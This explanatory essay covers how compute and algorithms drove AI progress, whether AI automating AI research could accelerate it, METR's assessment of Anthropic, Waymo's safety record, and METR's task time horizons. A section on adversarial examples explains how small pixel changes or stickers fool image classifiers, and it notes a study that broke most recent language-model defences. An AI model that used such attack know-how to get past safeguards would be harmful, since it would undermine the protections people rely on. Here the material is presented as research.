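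Ho and colleagues concluded that 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models over the period they studied came from more computing power, and the rest from better algorithms. On this evidence, computing power mattered more than ideas, but much of that power was available only because companies chose to pay for it.

They can keep doing so as long as AI earns enough money or investors are willing to lend it. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that the total capacity of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity would grow more than 150,000-fold in ten years, so limits on factories,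 electricity or money will eventually slow the growth.

### Methods that need large computers

These estimates treat compute and ideas as separate contributions, which assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on a small computer as on a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

Ho and colleagues' estimates implied that algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations of the period from small models and measured the loss in efficiency. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other publications that the untested innovations added less than another tenfold, making the total gain less than 100-fold.

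Most of the missing gain came from the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, which can process many tokens in parallel. Developers began to make this switch around 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. When they extrapolated this to the largest models and added the other innovations, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

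A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two methods do equally well with one unit of compute, but the old method needs N^1.2 units to match what the new one achieves with N. The new method is then about four times as efficient with 1,000 units, 16 times with a million, and 100 times with 10 billion. A researcher who could run only the smallest experiment would see little reason to adopt the new method.

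Crediting the whole gain to an idea is therefore misleading. People had to invent the transformer, but most of its advantage appeared only because they also had very large computers. Moravec noticed something similar in the 1990s in programs that read printed text. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that algorithmic progress for small models had been far slower than people had assumed.

Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, also combined a new method with more computation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI performance. On three of the measures, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several things changed over the same few months, including how much computation models used to answer and how much developers relied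 on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The curves can't show how much each change contributed.

The fourth measure, on which models had no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI noted that the other three measures focused on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so progress may have been slower on tasks that are harder to check.

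Some of the acceleration may also have come from moving compute to a new use, reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it 50-fold by making the whole budget about 1.5 times as large. Once it takes half the budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget does. For this reason *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth in the length of tasks AI could complete would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. Measurements at Anthropic later in 2026 instead showed progress speeding up, possibly because AI was contributing to research.

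### Whether researchers can replace chips

AI companies have begun to use AI to do AI research. This could make progress depend less on computing power, because a company that can run thousands of AI researchers has far more research labour than before. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so many more ideas are of little use to a company that can test only a few of them.

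Economists describe such a situation with a production function, which gives the output that people get from different amounts of each input. A common form is

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here Y is the effective amount of research, L is research labour by people and AIs, K is the compute available for experiments, and a is the weight on labour. The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and adding labour can raise Y without limit even if compute stays fixed. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on Y. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1 − a), and Y has no ceiling, but each extra unit of labour adds less than the one before.

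The table shows how much research increases if a company adds labour but no compute, with both inputs starting at 1 and a equal to one half.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
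| 0 | no increase | no increase | no increase |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Using data from 2014 to 2024, they compared how much compute and staff OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used with the prices of each. If compute becomes cheap relative to researchers and companies respond by using much more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

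The first version of the analysis, which measures compute as the amount of computation a company can do, gave an elasticity of 2.58. That would make a large acceleration possible without more chips. The second version instead counts how many experiments a company can run at the scale of the leading models, which grow every year. Its estimate was about zero, which would rule out such an acceleration. A company with 1,000 times as much compute as it had a decade ago can't run any more full-size experiments if each one also takes 1,000 times as much.

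The choice between these estimates depends on whether researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments. If they can, clever researchers can make progress with the chips they have. Gundlach and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, because a small experiment would have missed most of the transformer's advantage. But they detected the trend by training models at several moderate sizes and extrapolating, which takes far less computing power than training the largest ones. Neither estimate is very secure, because four companies over 11 years provide at most 44 yearly observations.

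*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson and published by the research organisation Forethought, sets out the case that automating AI research could make software progress accelerate. If AI could do all the work of AI researchers, better software would let the same chips run more or better artificial researchers, who would then improve the software further. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so progress accelerates only if research capacity grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty.

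They express this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling in efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the pace is constant if r is exactly 1. If the first doubling takes six months and r is 2, the next three take about 4.2, 3.0 and 2.1 months. If r is one half, they take 12, 24 and 48 months, and progress slows instead of exploding. Forethought's researchers thought that r could well be above 1. In a later analysis, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a probability of about 60% that such a loop would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

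A fixed supply of chips makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45, and r measures the returns when both grow together. If only labour grows, r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to keep speeding up. Davidson has replied to this kind of objection by arguing that better researchers could choose more informative experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models. More efficient training would also reduce the compute needed for every experiment. These are good reasons to expect some acceleration, but they do not show that it would continue for years.

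In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) consider at least some speed-up plausible, although shortages of compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could dampen it. They also point to human review as a constraint. AI systems might make mistakes more often than human researchers, and they produce work faster than people can check it. If AI systems finish 1,000 experiments a week and the staff can review 100, the company has to ignore the other 900 or trust them unchecked. More reliable AI would ease this constraint directly, so reliability could determine how much the extra labour is worth. Chan and colleagues found little data on how often errors introduced by AI get past human reviewers.

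### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. AP reports that it accepts no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

Between 12 August and 29 October, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal records. These covered benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, how much code people were writing, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

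METR's main public measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic had adapted it from an Epoch AI index. The team estimated that the score of Anthropic's best model rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

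METR gave reasons the estimate might be too high. The index concentrates on well-specified tasks with answers that a computer can check, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make its recent progress look faster by comparison. But the estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent months and the index had sometimes understated real-world improvements.

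Even the lower estimates are higher than some informed people had expected. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recalled that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute was still growing, but its growth had not sped up. METR tentatively estimated that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. At that share, if progress rose from 10 points a year to 20, AI's help would account for about 8 of the extra 10 points.

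The help came mostly from AI assisting human researchers rather than working alone, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The team found no bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that was likely to stop further progress within a year. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

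According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers hard to interpret. A company's progress also may not speed up as much as its staff's productivity. If research depends on labour to the power 0.55, as in the earlier example, and compute stays fixed, a 12-fold increase in labour would speed up progress only 3.9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would require about 3.5 times as much labour.

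Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer the increase in labour from the amount of code (Kwa 2026). Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research need not have grown eightfold, but Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

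### What Anthropic redacted and what compute explains

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists some of the missing material, including estimates of how much training had accelerated, forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Anthropic also removed the breakdown of its progress into compute, data and algorithms, which outsiders would most need to judge whether chips or ideas limit progress.

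Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable concern, but METR acknowledged that the redactions left the public relying on METR's judgement more than it should have to. Some of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's own researchers were sure which was right.

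Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies also use compute to test ideas before they train a finished model. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its R&D compute to match.

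Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's production function, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast, and the extra compute accounts for almost half of the increase, measured in doublings. After allowing for the contribution of compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%, whereas METR puts it at 80%.

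The two figures differ partly because they assign credit differently. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made them more useful, AI indirectly caused the whole increase. But the distinction matters for efforts to slow AI down. If the acceleration needs both labour and compute, a government could reduce it by limiting the compute that companies use for research, which is why Tadepalli thinks his result favours such rules. The rules would achieve much less if labour can easily replace compute, because artificial researchers would find ways to make progress with the chips they already had.

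## Driverless cars as a test of learned software, 2004 to 2026

More compute and better methods have made AI more capable, but not necessarily dependable enough to work without supervision. Driverless cars are a good test of this because they rely heavily on software that learned from examples, they have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, and US regulators require companies to report their crashes. The cars' record also tests Kurzweil's hope that self-organising methods would avoid the brittleness of hand-written rules.

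### What training replaced

Moravec had seen learning replace hand-written rules in programs that read printed text, and it later did the same in programs that recognise objects. To build a program that recognises stop signs, for example, developers can train a neural network on thousands of labelled photographs, adjusting its weights slightly after each wrong answer until most answers are right.

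Learned software had a clear success in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described a network trained on 1.2 million photographs to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up in that year's ImageNet contest. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards, so the result owed a lot to faster chips, but it also required people to label more than a million photographs.

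### Adversarial examples and unfamiliar conditions

Learned software proved brittle in its own way. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) showed that changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Other networks, even ones trained on different photographs, often misclassified the same altered pictures, which researchers call adversarial examples.

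Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* how such tiny changes can matter. Suppose a network multiplies each colour value in a picture by a weight and adds up the results. Small random changes barely move the total, because their effects mostly cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can nudge every value in the direction that raises the total. For a picture with n values, this moves the total roughly √n times as far as random changes of the same size, or nearly 400 times as far when n is 150,000. The researchers argued that real networks, though more complicated, behave similarly enough for the attack to work.

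The attack also works on physical objects. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and their network classified it as a speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car.

More computing power has only slowly made neural networks less vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool them. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained networks on such examples and reached 74% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small pictures, a record at the time. The best networks got nearly all of the pictures right when there was no attack. The researchers predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90% with larger training runs, and that getting close to this would take an impractical amount of compute. Language models have a similar problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues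 broke 12 recent defences, most of them with success rates above 90%.

Attacks on real cars are harder. Wang and colleagues (2025) tried published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of cars already on sale. Some worked every time on a particular system, but most did much worse than in the laboratory, partly because the systems kept signs in memory after detecting them.

Most drivers never meet an attacker, so ordinary unfamiliar conditions probably matter more than attacks. Researchers use the term distribution shift when the conditions a system meets in use differ from those in its training data. Torralba and Efros showed in 2011 that programs trained on one collection of photographs did worse on others. Even a small difference can reduce accuracy. When Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test pictures by nearly the same procedure as the originals, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage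 points.

Broader training data helps learned software handle unfamiliar inputs. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, closed up to three-quarters of the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar test sets. But a car will still meet situations that were rare or absent in its data, and it can't always stop safely to wait for help.

### From the desert races to paying passengers

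In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to finish a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. None of the 15 starters finished, and the best covered 7.4 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours.

If computing power doubled every two years, chips would have become only about 1.7 times as powerful between the races, while the best distance grew 18-fold. The courses differed, but better software, sensors and testing must explain most of the improvement. Stanley's team let part of the software learn from a person's driving. Ground the person had driven over was evidently safe, so the program adjusted its settings until it stopped classifying such ground as an obstacle.

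In 2007, six of the 11 finalists in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars, completed a course with traffic on a closed air base. Google began its own driverless car project in 2009 and hired several people who had competed in DARPA's races.

A car that works most of the time can seem closer to a finished product than it is. As early as 1995, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of 2,849 miles. They controlled the speed themselves and had to steer for the other roughly 50 miles.

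Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. Google's project, now called Waymo, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing them. Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025.

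Two of its competitors had meanwhile run into situations their designers had not prepared for. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, note that a single crash helped shut down each programme. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a car from General Motors' Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then pulled over to the side of the road, which would have been sensible after a minor collision, and dragged her along.

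### Why each nine takes so long

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance software from 2017 to 2022, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about the same amount of work. On this view, building a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first of many steps that each take about as much work.

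A simple model shows why. Suppose a car can't handle ten kinds of situation that each occur once in 10,000 miles, ten that occur once in 100,000 miles, ten that occur once in a million, and so on. At first it fails about once in 900 miles. If engineers fix the ten most common problems, it fails about once in 9,000 miles, which is one more nine of reliability. The next nine takes another ten fixes, which is about the same amount of engineering work, but the company has to drive ten times as far to find the problems. It can add nines at a steady pace only if its fleet or simulator covers ten times as many useful miles for each nine as for the one before.

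Waymo's reports to California give a rough idea of how fast its software improved. In the 14 months to November 2015, test drivers had to take over from the software about once every 1,244 miles. By 2020, it was about once every 30,000 miles. That is a 24-fold improvement, or about 1.4 nines, in five years. The figures are imperfect because the company decided which interventions to count and the roads it tested on changed.

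### How many miles would prove a car safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the usual formula for failure-free testing to driverless cars. The US road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, or about one death every 92 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than human drivers, a company would have to drive them about three times that distance, or 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Even cars with half the human death rate would pass this test only about 22% of the time.

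Since some deaths are likely, Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. That takes about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, where 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Finally, they asked how many miles it would take to show that the cars were safer than human drivers.

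| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower, they would have to drive 215 billion miles to show it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended simulations, pilot projects and rules that regulators could revise as evidence arrived.

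Paddock told Automotive Fleet that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. This turned out to be too pessimistic for injuries, because the difference was much larger than 20%. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 6.3 reported injuries over 8.2 million miles, and would cause two or fewer only about 5% of the time. A car that was 80% safer would usually cause two or fewer. Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

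### Waymo's record to June 2026

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that, whoever was at fault, they were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have been (about 180 instead of about 1,020), and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (three instead of 58).

The human figures come from police reports in the same areas, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This raises the human injury rate to 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower, so the correction does not explain most of the difference.

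The comparison group is everyone on the road, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a stricter comparison, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Newer cars are a somewhat stricter comparison, and in a Swiss Re and Waymo study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, the robotaxis still had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models.

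Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked the claim independently. They read companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. About half the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which partly explains the lower injury rate.

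The size of the benefit still depends on the comparison, especially in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, which gives a 90% reduction. Teoh and colleagues used a rate of 1.27, which covers the wider urban area and leaves out unreported crashes, and this gives a 76% reduction. For all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, the reduction was only 35%.

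Reports of individual crashes support the same conclusion as the totals. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The mistakes Waymo's cars made were mostly from being too cautious, such as stopping in a bad place.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The total mileage is close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure was for miles without a death. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in San Francisco and Arizona, and a later one in Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but the human death rate RAND used includes deaths regardless of fault.

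If the crashes in San Francisco and Arizona caused the only two deaths in the 271.3 million miles, the death rate would be about 0.7 per 100 million miles. With so few deaths, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3, well above the human rate. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths.

### Closed lanes and stopped school buses

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025. From early April 2026, its cars repeatedly drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). This kind of recall usually involves a software update rather than a garage visit.

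Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the problem came back. Citing the company's filings, Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Two days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that officials also cited a car that had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. None of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

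On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed lanes, for which the company had not yet found a lasting remedy. The other followed a collision in May, when a car correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the car drove on as if the signal no longer applied. Waymo had already updated the software to fix this.

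Waymo has also had trouble getting its cars to stop for school buses. It recalled its software in December 2025 because cars had passed buses that had stopped for children. Regulators opened a new inquiry in November 2026, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after the company deployed its fix.

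These failures are compatible with the 82% figure, which excludes freeways and counts only crashes. They are also rare. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so the 11 closed-lane entries occurred over nearly 3 million rides, or about one in 260,000. The rate per freeway ride must be higher, since most rides are on ordinary streets. A regulator could reasonably find even a low rate unacceptable, because a single entry might kill several construction workers.

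Frequent updates also make the long record harder to interpret. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that today's software and vehicles may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo replies that splitting the miles by software version would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. Both points are fair. The full record is good evidence that the company has produced safe versions so far, but weaker evidence about how the latest version handles a rare situation.

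### How much of the improvement came from chips

Nobody outside Waymo can say exactly how much each factor contributed. Modern driving software needs fast chips, both to train large networks and to run them in a moving car. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh et al., 2025), a Waymo study, found that models trained on about 500,000 hours of driving predicted traffic and planned better as training compute grew. The gains followed a power law, in which each equal percentage improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If ten times the compute halved the errors, for example, cutting them to a tenth would take about 2,000 times the original compute. The best models also needed more driving data as they grew.

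Sensors probably matter too. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla has data from millions of customers' cars but relies on cameras. The Los Angeles Times reported that in October 2026 Tesla was only just extending its Austin service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and that Musk said the main problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night. This is weak evidence that sensors matter, because Tesla also started its service much later than Waymo.

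Waymo has also made the task easier by limiting where its cars drive. They stay in areas that it has mapped in advance and, in California, that the state has approved. The cities in its safety data get little snow. The cars therefore drive mostly in familiar conditions, and one that leaves those conditions by mistake may not cope. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a routing error sent a car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. About two minutes later, a driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

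Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote staff in unclear situations, so the crash record reflects both the software and the help it receives. This works best when few cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit signals that day, but so many requested safety confirmation from staff that replies were delayed, and some cars blocked the streets while they waited.

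## How errors limit the length of tasks AI can finish, 2023 to 2026

Waymo can count its cars' failures per mile because a mistake on one trip rarely affects the next, but when an AI agent works for hours on a single job, an early mistake can ruin everything it does afterwards. If such mistakes are common enough, an agent could be very good at each small step and still be unable to finish a long task.

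### LeCun's argument that errors multiply

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this argument against language models in talks he gave in 2023. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. LeCun supposed that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

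(1 − e)^n,

which shrinks exponentially as n grows. If e is one in 1,000, a 10,000-token answer is almost never right. LeCun concluded that developers could not fix this without a major redesign.

The formula is the same as the one for a task of 100 steps, and it also assumes that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Both assumptions are doubtful for language models. Most tokens in a long answer are easy, and mistakes tend to occur at a few hard choices. Suppose a 2,000-token proof depends on five such choices and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will succeed 59% of the time, and explaining the same proof at twice the length would not lower that rate unless the extra tokens added new chances for error.

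The assumption that errors are never corrected matters more. A model that has written a faulty line of code can run a test, see it fail and rewrite the line, so the mistake delays the task but does not ruin it. Suppose an agent writes a million tokens during a task and succeeds half the time. By LeCun's formula, e would have to be about one in 1.4 million, which is hard to believe because these systems visibly make mistakes far more often. The agent probably makes many mistakes and repairs nearly all of them. The length of task it can finish then depends on how often it leaves a mistake unrepaired. LeCun's argument gives no way to estimate that rate, so researchers had to measure how success rates fall as tasks get longer.

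### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed measuring AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. A computer scores every answer.

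To find out how long the tasks take, METR recorded more than 800 attempts by professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and spent 2,529 hours in total. It took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task, and estimated the length of 21 tasks for which it had no human times. Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its success rates:

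P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives 50%. The slope β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 0.8, the agent should succeed on about 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length instead of being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on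 another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

They also read some of the failed attempts, which bear directly on LeCun's second assumption. In 12 of 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the model kept repeating an action that did not work. o1, a later model, did this in only two of 32 failed attempts. So models can get better at recovering from mistakes, and they had improved a great deal in about a year. In half of its failed attempts, o1 gave up too early.

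### From two hours to 27 hours

Progress has since sped up. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

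The 27 hours apply to tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse when METR gave them tasks that depend more on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

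Estimates for the longest tasks are imprecise too. METR had warned that its previous set of tasks contained too few long ones to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

The 80% horizon has not always grown as fast as the 50% horizon. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The model was better than its predecessors at long tasks but about as dependable on shorter ones. Even so, the 80% horizon grew about 16-fold in little more than a year, from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet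 in early 2025 to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

### A half-life for AI agents

An agent with an eight-hour time horizon may fail at a 16-hour task, even if the task consists of two eight-hour tasks in a row. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested an explanation that resembles LeCun's formula. If the agent has a 50% chance of completing each eight-hour task, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

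Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate λ for each minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = e^(−λt).

To find the longest task that the agent completes with probability p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t, which gives T_p = −ln(p)/λ. Dividing by the 50% horizon removes λ:

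T_p / T_50 = ln(p)/ln(0.5).

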